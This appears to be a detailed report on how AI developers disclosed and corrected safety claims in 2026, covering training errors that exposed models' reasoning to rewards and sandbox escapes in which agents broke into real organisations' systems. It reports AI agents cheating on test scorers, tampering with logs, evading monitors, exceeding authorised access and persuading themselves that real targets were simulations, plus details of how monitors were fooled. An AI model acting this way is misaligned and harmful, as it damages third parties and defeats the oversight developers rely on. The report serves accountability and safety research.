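Taken literally, the changelog entry is wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in the same paragraph that some of the examples Opus 4.5 learned to imitate in supervised learning contained reasoning by earlier models, so Opus 4.5 was trained on chains of thought, although not its own. Anthropic's claim in the paragraph is narrower, about rewards and penalties, and that is probably what it meant by the changelog entry too.

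The word "practice" also suggests a longer history than the paragraph supports. The paragraph names three models, all from the 4.5 generation. Opus 4 had come out only that May, and by Redwood's account Anthropic had recently acknowledged that Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to training rewards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic added that the training of some earlier models could "in principle" have penalised unwanted content in their reasoning. Someone who read only the December changelog could easily have concluded that no Claude model had ever had this problem.

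The narrower claim may well be true of the 4.5 models, since none of the three models that Anthropic named as affected by the larger error belongs to that generation. But in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to avoid direct influences for the 4.5 models, whereas in December it had stated flatly that there were none. The later errors showed that such attempts can fail without anyone noticing. They weaken the December assurance without refuting it, because they are evidence that Anthropic could be mistaken about what its own reward code was reading. The April passage does not list the older models that Anthropic rechecked, though the company redacted part of it.

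### Two errors in the training of Claude Opus 4.6

The small error that Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card let the model's reasoning affect the reward signal in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a training task. In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. A disproportionate share of these episodes occurred in the later parts of training.

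The low share does not rule out an effect, because a model might plausibly write something alarming in its reasoning on these tasks, and the effects of training near the end have less time to wear off. Still, a reader would reasonably have taken "<0.01%" as the full extent of the problem in Opus 4.6.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that a different error had exposed the model's reasoning to training rewards in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score the quality of responses. Anthropic wrote that the error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

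Redwood later wrote that all three models had their reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes. Anthropic gives the 8% figure in a passage about Mythos Preview and adds that the error "also affected" the other two models, without giving a share for either. If the share for Opus 4.6 was similar, the true exposure was more than 800 times the figure in its card. The difference could be much smaller if only a few of the faulty tasks were in use when Opus 4.6 was trained.

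For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the April disclosure was a later caveat, made in one sentence of a document about another model. It does not mention the "<0.01%" figure or tell readers of the older card to disregard it. A copy of the Opus 4.6 card with a changelog to 6 March 2026 contains only the smaller figure, but it predates the disclosure by a month. A copy of the Sonnet 4.6 card, whose last logged changes were revised BrowseComp scores and a formatting fix, also dates from before April. Anthropic may have amended either card since, which only the latest copies would show.

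The omission would matter most in the Opus 4.6 card's section on keeping secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete an ordinary task while carrying out a harmful one without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the secret task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons why its newer models did not reliably mention such tasks: they had learned from older models' reasoning, and they sometimes did their thinking in the visible answer. The error disclosed in April is a third possible reason, which readers of the March copy could not have considered.

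Anthropic returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report, which gives its latest account of the error and is a better starting point than the April figure. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses that part under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

### How much Anthropic's argument depended on the reasoning

Anthropic wrote in April that it did not know whether the exposure had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it had plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets. It still rated the overall risk from the model acting on bad goals as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

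Anthropic could do so partly because it had claimed little for the reasoning text. It had "little confidence" that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of how it reasons, and did not consider reading that account a reliable way to catch harmful intent. It claimed only that Mythos Preview needs to write out long chains of reasoning to do hard tasks. If a topic never appears in the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step planning about it.

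This claim is about what the model needs to write, whereas the errors mainly risk changing what it tends to write. A model that can do a task only by writing out the steps will still have to write them after its reasoning is exposed to rewards, but it may stop writing things that would be penalised. Redwood draws a similar distinction and thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly affects what a model tends to write.

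Anthropic tested whether paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning hurt its performance in mathematics, as a check for hidden content. It did not, so the model was apparently not storing useful information in odd wording. The card for Opus 4.6 describes the same kind of test in more detail. Anthropic trained one copy of the untuned base model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's mathematical transcripts, and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition.

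These results are evidence against a secret code, but the model in OpenAI's experiment left its intent out of its reasoning altogether, so a paraphrase would omit it too. Anthropic also conceded that some harmful acts, such as subtly doing poor work on safety research, may not take much step-by-step reasoning. For those acts, its limited claim offers little reassurance, and it matters more whether a model tends to mention what it is doing.

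The secrecy tests are some help here because Anthropic ran them on Mythos Preview after the faulty training, so any effect of the error on the model's secrecy should show up in the scores, whether or not Anthropic can identify the cause. When it wrote long chains of thought in SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic called this change "modest but notable". But the secret is given in the test prompt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model may let such a secret slip more easily than a goal it had acquired in training.

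### The April changelog

Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it. The new version still has 7 April on the cover but opens with a changelog dated 10 April. One of the four entries records new page numbers, and another records a change to a passage about secret-keeping, which now refers to Anthropic's evaluations in general rather than a specific one. The other two record safety claims that Anthropic narrowed.

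One of these claims was about the system that monitors training for bad behaviour. Anthropic tested how much the system catches, using known examples of reward hacking and data from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

| Passage | 7 April | 10 April |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic tested | The monitoring system | "a key component" of it |
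| Examples of reward hacking | A "diverse set" | A "set" |
| Result | Caught all the misalignment data reliably and about 90% of the hacks | Unchanged |
| Conclusion | The monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect) observability" | Unchanged |

Anthropic's conclusion still covers the monitoring as a whole, although the company now described a test of only one part. How much can be inferred about the whole from that part's score depends on how the parts are combined. If any of several detectors can raise an alarm, the full system will catch at least as much as the one Anthropic tested, but if a later stage can dismiss the tested part's alarms, the full system could catch less. Anthropic did not explain which arrangement it uses, and it may have had good reasons for secrecy.

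In a harder version of the test, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts to make the cheating less noticeable. With one attempt per hack, it never got a hack below the threshold at which the monitor would report a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considered the second setup unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. The argument is reasonable, but after the reward code error, it depends on Anthropic knowing for certain what information its training rewards have access to.

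The narrowed claim also supported an important part of the risk argument. Anthropic rated the protection its training process provides as "moderately strong" and listed its reasons in rough order of importance. Its monitoring of training data was part of the first reason. Anthropic did not change the rating on 10 April.

Anthropic also narrowed its claim about the future. In the original introduction, it wrote that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards "in order to keep risks low" and believed it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the revision, it claimed an achievable path to "significant improvement" for "at least the alignment failure modes we have identified in Mythos Preview".

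In the changelog, Anthropic explains that the passage is about problems like those in Mythos Preview and does not cover all future risks, but does not mention that the promised outcome also became weaker. A large improvement could still leave the risk high, particularly if models become more capable in the meantime. Anthropic marked the correction promptly and in the right document, but readers need the original text to see how much the company weakened its claim.

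### What it would have taken to notice

Redwood Research thought the 8% error reflected badly on Anthropic's processes, especially because the company had already found the smaller one. It guessed that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for ensuring they all kept the reasoning hidden. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a process to catch most faulty tasks before training should have taken a couple of weeks.

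Redwood called these guesses wild speculation, but simple arithmetic supports the main one. It proposed that somebody inspect what the reward code received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

For an error in 0.01% of episodes, the chance of finding one is about 1%, and raising that to 95% would take roughly 30,000 episodes. Redwood therefore judged the smaller error much harder to spot. It suggested an automatic test that scales better, in which the developer changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

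The calculation assumes that the inspector knows to look for exposed reasoning. Anthropic screened its training tasks for rewards that a model could exploit, but admitted that the screening missed some problems. The company may also have found the smaller error too late to protect Mythos Preview, if most of the training was already complete.

Redwood did not regard the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk argument relied little on the chain of thought and the company tried harder at the parts it did rely on. Redwood worried that a developer that cannot tell what data its reward code uses may make similar mistakes with the data it holds back for safety tests, and that a later, more capable model could do far more damage if those tests wrongly led the developer to think it was safe.

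### OpenAI's disclosure

In the same piece, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure. The following month, OpenAI undercut that judgement by disclosing that some of its graders had been able to read the chain of thought in earlier runs. It found this by scanning those runs with a system it had built to detect training on reasoning automatically. A grader here is a language model that scores a transcript, and the score feeds into the reward.

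OpenAI published its findings in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (RL is reinforcement learning). Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* names two of the affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories, which are complete records of a model's attempts at a task.

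That share is much lower than Anthropic's 8%, but the two are hard to compare. Redwood found it unclear whether the 1.5% referred to all of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning or only part of it. Neither company disclosed its total amount of training, so the smaller share could represent more exposed episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and offered three kinds of evidence:

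- Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not.
- A score for monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained models with graders that saw their reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the training of any affected model that OpenAI had released.

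OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected. A repeat run is the most direct check available because it can compare models that differ in little besides the error. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, possibly because of the cost. That result would have been more useful, since GPT-5.4 Thinking is meant for long reasoning.

Anthropic had offered nothing comparable in its April passage, but it had also claimed less, writing that it did not know whether the error mattered. OpenAI needed evidence because it argued that the error probably did not matter.

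The disclosure was a new document, so its effect on OpenAI's earlier safety claims depends on what the company had written about training and reasoning in the cards for the affected models. To check whether OpenAI then changed those cards, someone would need a full list of the models and would have to compare each card before and after the disclosure. Until that is done, it is too early to say whether OpenAI corrected the cards or left the disclosure out of them.

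### Why Redwood's concern mostly went away

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. As a hypothetical example, if someone put the risk of deploying a model at 1% and raised it to 2% on learning that graders had seen its reasoning, removing 80% of that increase would lower the estimate to 1.2%.

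Before seeing the data, Redwood Research thought access to the reasoning could plausibly have had a large, easily measurable effect. OpenAI's results ruled that out. The remaining 20% was for effects that the measurements could have missed.

The comparison of graders was not very sensitive. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If, for example, small prompt changes alone make graders disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Even an effect that rare could add up over a very long training run.

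Redwood described a case that would fit all the published data. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for bad ends. The grader marks these down and treats everything else normally. The model gradually learns to stop mentioning such goals, and because its reasoning is otherwise the same, the monitorability score does not move. The share of all trajectories in which this happens would be tiny:

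1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 15 in every million

Redwood's page gives the product of 1.5% and 0.1% as 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high. The error matters because Redwood uses this number to argue that OpenAI's training is so extensive that even this fraction of it may exceed the amount in nearly all published research on how training damages monitorability. A footnote reaches 1.5e-4 correctly by multiplying the 1.5% by 1%, the rate of disagreement that OpenAI's comparison could not exclude. With a guess of ten trillion tokens for the whole run, that comes to 1.5 billion tokens. The argument therefore holds for a grader that reacts to the reasoning 1% of the time, but at a rate of 0.1% the total would be only about 150 million tokens.

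OpenAI's deliberate experiments were the best reply to this argument, and Redwood found them compelling for the properties OpenAI had examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change some properties much faster than others. A model could stop occasionally admitting to bad goals long before the general tone of its reasoning changed. Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the ones Redwood was worried about.

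OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they considered the hypothetical case unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough trajectories to know that the model was not stating bad goals in one of every thousand. Redwood tentatively estimated about a 3% chance that the error had suppressed a worrying admission of this kind.

OpenAI thought that even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something damaging, because planning the act would leave traces that the training had not penalised. OpenAI would mainly have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models could also inherit the problem, because OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the output of older ones.

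In a footnote to the April update, Anthropic also traced Mythos Preview's early training back through successive generations to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An older model's reasoning may have shaped its successors, which is one reason to correct its card even if few people still use it.

Redwood thought it very plausible that such inheritance harmed monitorability more than OpenAI's small accident had. It said the same of spillover, in which rewarding tidy answers also makes the reasoning tidier, even though no grader sees the reasoning. A developer could therefore prevent every accident like OpenAI's and still end up with reasoning that conceals too much.

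### What OpenAI changed in the draft

OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft in the week before the review. Redwood at first struggled to assess it because the draft left out information that the main claims depended on. After hearing this, OpenAI's staff edited the post to answer all of Redwood's most important questions and address its main criticisms. The published argument was better supported than the draft, and readers know this only because Redwood described the difference.

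The edits left out the total amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood called this the most important fact missing from the post. It said the post looks very reasonable to readers who assume that the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, and somewhat weaker to those who count only the published evidence. It added that readers who suspect OpenAI chose what to report in order to reassure people should not find the post convincing at all.

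OpenAI could partly satisfy the more suspicious readers without revealing the size of its training runs. Redwood suggested publishing the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. This ratio would indicate how strongly the reasoning had influenced the reward, and outsiders could compare it with the pressure in published experiments.

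## Since June 2026: containment claims after agents reached real systems

To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, developers switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from doing so. The main protection left is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model away from the internet and other people's machines. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that testing this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". It had by then learned that some of its own tests were not properly contained.

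In the summer of 2026, agents (models acting through software tools over many steps) from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during security tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. The break-ins showed that isolation had failed and cast doubt on published claims that the models rarely went beyond what they were authorised to do. Both companies disclosed the incidents within a week of identifying them, but they were less thorough about correcting the safety claims they had already published.

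### What the cards had claimed

OpenAI published its card for the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July. It placed the models below Critical, the highest level of danger in its framework, and wrote that in cybersecurity tests they were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI was more guarded about whether the models stayed within scope, reporting that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". In one example, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's most capable model, to keep a job running, and it moved stored credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI suspected that the model's greater persistence was partly the cause and advised users to supervise long coding tasks.

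Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model does serious harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. It repeated the rating in the next Opus card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*. In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic reported catching Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, or more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate it described as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5.

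A rate below 0.01% still allows nearly 100 attempts per million completions, and it does not measure how serious they were. Anthropic later found that six of 141,006 test runs (about 0.004%) had led to break-ins. The two rates are not directly comparable because a run can contain many completions, but they show that a developer can truthfully report a tiny rate of misbehaviour even when its model has attacked a third party's systems.

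The 0.01% figure also came from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of the model. The break-ins happened in tests run with an outside partner, which Anthropic watched less closely. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Readers of the Opus 5 card could have thought the figure covered every place the model ran.

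### The dates, and who disclosed first

| Incident | Event | Discovery | First public account | Effect on published safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI followed on 21 July | The claim about hardened targets was still in the GPT-5.6 card on 25 August |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in its August risk report |
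| Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online during a UK AI Security Institute test | By 4 August | The Institute | The Institute, 4 August | Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating in its August risk report |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but did not know whose it was. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's infrastructure. Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose, because the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. It began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and without that review the public might never have heard of them.

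More cases followed. Anthropic still counted three incidents of its own on 31 August and later disclosed a fourth, which its first search had missed. Meta had an incident in August. In September, after press reports, Google confirmed an incident that had occurred in a test in May. On 10 September, the Australian government received a report about a June incident involving the country's Medicare portal. Judging whether these cases led to any corrections would require searching the developers' cards and risk reports from before and after each disclosure.

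OpenAI's announcement on 21 July was prompt but left out earlier incidents. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that one of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to a cyber evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

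Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. It published the GPT-5.6 card four days after the 5 July discovery. Whoever wrote the card may not have known about the discovery, since OpenAI reports that even the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was. But the company already had evidence that its isolation was failing.

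### GPT-5.6 Sol and hardened targets

OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face attack to a research model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In July OpenAI called the stronger model "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but in August OpenAI described it as an "internal-only research model prototype that was not intended for release". The difference matters because a pre-release model would normally get a system card eventually, but a prototype might never have a published safety claim to correct. Anthropic's risk reports partly close this gap because they also cover unreleased models.

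Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI also clarified that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. According to the technical report, however, a different internal model from the same family as Astra regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI stressed that this model had different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The clarification and the report can both be true, but a reader who saw only the clarification would think Astra was further removed from these events than it was. Dubach sees nothing wrong with such revisions as long as the company makes them openly.

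It is harder to tell what became of OpenAI's claim, in the GPT-5.6 card, that the models could not carry out attacks on "hardened" targets without human help. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident had shown autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

This undercuts the card's claim but doesn't necessarily refute it. The research model may have done everything that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, and GPT-5.6 Sol may then have reused the results. Agents running on either model had access to a shared message board, so GPT-5.6 Sol might also be able to complete an attack only with help. The card's claim describes what the models did in tests, so it could remain accurate in both cases. But readers care about the claim because it supports the rating below Critical, and a customer can run many agents together or combine GPT-5.6 with other tools. To defend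 the claim properly, OpenAI would need to state in the card how far GPT-5.6 Sol got without the stronger model's discoveries.

OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had never observed GPT-5.6 Sol take a level 4 misaligned action in its internal coding traffic. It grades such actions from 0 to 4 and reserves 4 for those that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The Hugging Face attack happened during security tests, so it does not contradict a statement about coding. But agents running on two models had coordinated for days to cheat on those tests, and a reader would want to know how OpenAI would grade that.

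The sentence about hardened targets was still in the card on 25 August, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach and one day before it published the technical report. OpenAI had edited the card in the meantime, on 3 August, to add a dated passage about an automated system for finding prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. It could have added a similar dated sentence about Hugging Face, and may have done so after 25 August. OpenAI wrote in a separate document on its August updates to GPT-5.6 that it had applied the same safeguards described in the July card.

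### The claim OpenAI defended with new evidence

OpenAI was justified in continuing to rely on those safeguards, because they were switched off in the tests that went wrong. It also offered new evidence for them. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, that rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each attempt OpenAI tested.

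How reassuring a hundredfold reduction is depends on the original rate and the number of agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all agents would attack outside systems without the safeguards, so that 0.5% would still do so with them. Among 1,200 agents, about the number in the Hugging Face incident, the expected number of attackers falls from 600 to six. If the agents behave independently, the chance of at least one attack is:

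1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Few customers run 1,200 agents on tasks this hard, and the reviewing model would stop some attacks. The original rate may also be far below half. But when agents can share what they find, one success may be enough, so a low rate per agent is poor evidence about the whole group.

OpenAI also claimed that the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that the models had been "highly explicit" in theirs about trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. So the reasoning text was still informative, despite the worries about training described earlier, but OpenAI had mainly monitored internal coding and had monitored research tests much less. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI expanded and revised the monitoring after the incident, and catching an attack that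 the monitor's designers had already studied is much easier than catching a new one.

OpenAI's account of the cause is less convincing. It described the incident as "an outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents. Its own data suggest that at least one of these was common. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test involved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

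(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The probing looks like a learned habit that would probably recur whenever a task seemed impossible. Audits of SWE-bench had already shown that faulty tasks made benchmark scores unreliable. In this case, faulty tasks also gave capable agents a reason to look for answers outside the test.

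Most of the rest of the report is about future practice. OpenAI promised stricter isolation, several independent layers of security, and faster ways to shut down an evaluation. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These measures should lower the risk from later tests, but they do not address what the July card claimed about GPT-5.6 Sol.

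The report also has a section titled "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI presumably meant that it had designed the environment to be secure, since it says elsewhere that the restrictions "proved insufficient". Readers who skim the headings will come away thinking the environment was secure, which the incident disproved.

### What the outside investigators could check

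OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

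The findings made it harder to see the break-in as a simple accident. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents developed a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. In its own summary, OpenAI similarly called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

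The investigation covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had set. OpenAI's own timeline runs from 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to the internal service, to the escalation on 19 July and the clean-up after it. The investigators' figures therefore cover seven of roughly 90 days and leave out the weeks in which OpenAI missed its early warnings. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of those weeks. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

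That criticism is fair about the scope, but a narrow outside investigation is still better than none. OpenAI published its report on the same day as the investigators', so readers could compare the two. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, METR had urged developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious. By then METR had documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which is further reason to doubt that the Hugging Face attack was an outlier.

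### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The models therefore had some reason to treat the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

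The three models responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

- Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026.
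- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest model had stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The incidents complicate the earlier worry about evaluation awareness, which was that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5 mistook reality for a test and behaved worse because it thought its actions were harmless. A model trained on many simulated scenarios could do both. Good results in simulations would then make the model look safer than it is, since it sometimes cannot tell when it is no longer in a simulation.

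The UK AI Security Institute's incident weakened Anthropic's operational explanation, because the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". The alignment issues were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to preserve a belief that suits it, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic did not attribute its change of view to the Institute's findings, but they are the most obvious reason for it.

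Anthropic's judgement changed substantially in a month, and it published the new one in a separate post. A copy of the July post that links to the August one still contains the original judgement. Its only dated correction, from 3 August, fixes the name of the evaluation in which OpenAI's incident occurred. Under this report's definitions, the new judgement is a later caveat. Anthropic had promised to update the July post "if any details change", and its view of the cause was more important than the name of another company's test.

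Anthropic pointed out that it had described both alignment issues in earlier system cards. This defends those cards well if they stated how serious the consequences could be. The earlier descriptions also make Anthropic's first explanation harder to understand, because it already knew of these tendencies when it wrote that the failure was mainly operational.

### What Anthropic tested again

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in re-examining its earlier evidence about how its models behave, running automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run with its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden external resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

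It also tested a theory about the cause by deliberately training a model on 80 training environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulated versions of the OpenAI and UK AI Security Institute incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several released Anthropic models misbehaved less.

The experiment supports Anthropic's view that rewarding cheating in training can produce this kind of recklessness. It is weaker evidence that the released models are safe. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so a released model may have behaved well because it recognised the simulation. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had also gone through Anthropic's usual training and still attacked real organisations.

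In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic rated the protection its training process provides as "moderately strong". In an August post, it wrote that its system for reviewing training environments was "under strain" by that spring because teams were producing environments faster than they could be vetted. In April it froze changes to these environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic now suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. It did not mention the April rating in this part of the post.

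Anthropic also changed how it runs tests, which had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to check before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should contain instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than factual claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the factual claim is false and may lead the model to think that anything it reaches must be simulated.

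Anthropic had not yet determined to what extent its models knew they were on the real internet. It planned an independent review with METR and promised to say more about its security in its next risk report.

### From "very low" to "low"

The incidents did change one of Anthropic's published conclusions. Its ratings of alignment risk in 2026 ran as follows:

| Document | Date | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
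| Mythos Preview risk update | 7 April | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Sonnet 5 card | 30 June | Very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 card | 24 July | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August risk report | 14 August | Low |
| Opus 5.5 card | After the August report | Low |

*Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the Opus 5 rating in full. Anthropic gave the Sonnet 5 rating in the summary of that model's card.

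These ratings were not independent. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5's risk was very low because it had assessed Claude Fable 5 as posing very low risk and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. It had used a similar argument for Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Opus 4.8 inherited the earlier model's risk profile without a new risk report. Its author does not think the model is unsafe, only that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows.

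Giving a new model an older model's rating is sensible when the two are closely similar and the older assessment is sound, but it also carries over any mistake in that assessment. Anthropic's test logs had contained evidence of trouble since April, and the company issued at least two more "very low" ratings before anyone found it.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and halted its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It identified all three incidents on 24 July, the date on the Opus 5 card. The card's summary does not mention them. A document of nearly 200 pages takes time to prepare, and Anthropic could not responsibly have reassessed its rating within hours. But it could have added a dated note to the card that day saying that it was reviewing possible incidents.

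Anthropic published the higher rating three weeks later in a report covering all its models, so that rating also applied to Opus 5. The copy of the Opus 5 card dated 24 July gives the old rating and has no changelog, so anyone who reads only that copy won't learn of the higher rating.

Three weeks is quick compared with most of the responses described so far, and Anthropic changed the headline rating, the part readers are most likely to remember. But Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "low" and "very low", so an outsider cannot tell whether it now thinks a catastrophe is slightly more likely or several times as likely.

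## Outside trackers and critics

A reader with only one copy of a system card can easily miss an unmarked edit or a correction that appears in another document. Outsiders find such changes by comparing saved copies, checking whether companies kept their promises, or reading the cards closely. Others grade the companies, but a grade seldom shows which document changed.

### Comparing saved copies

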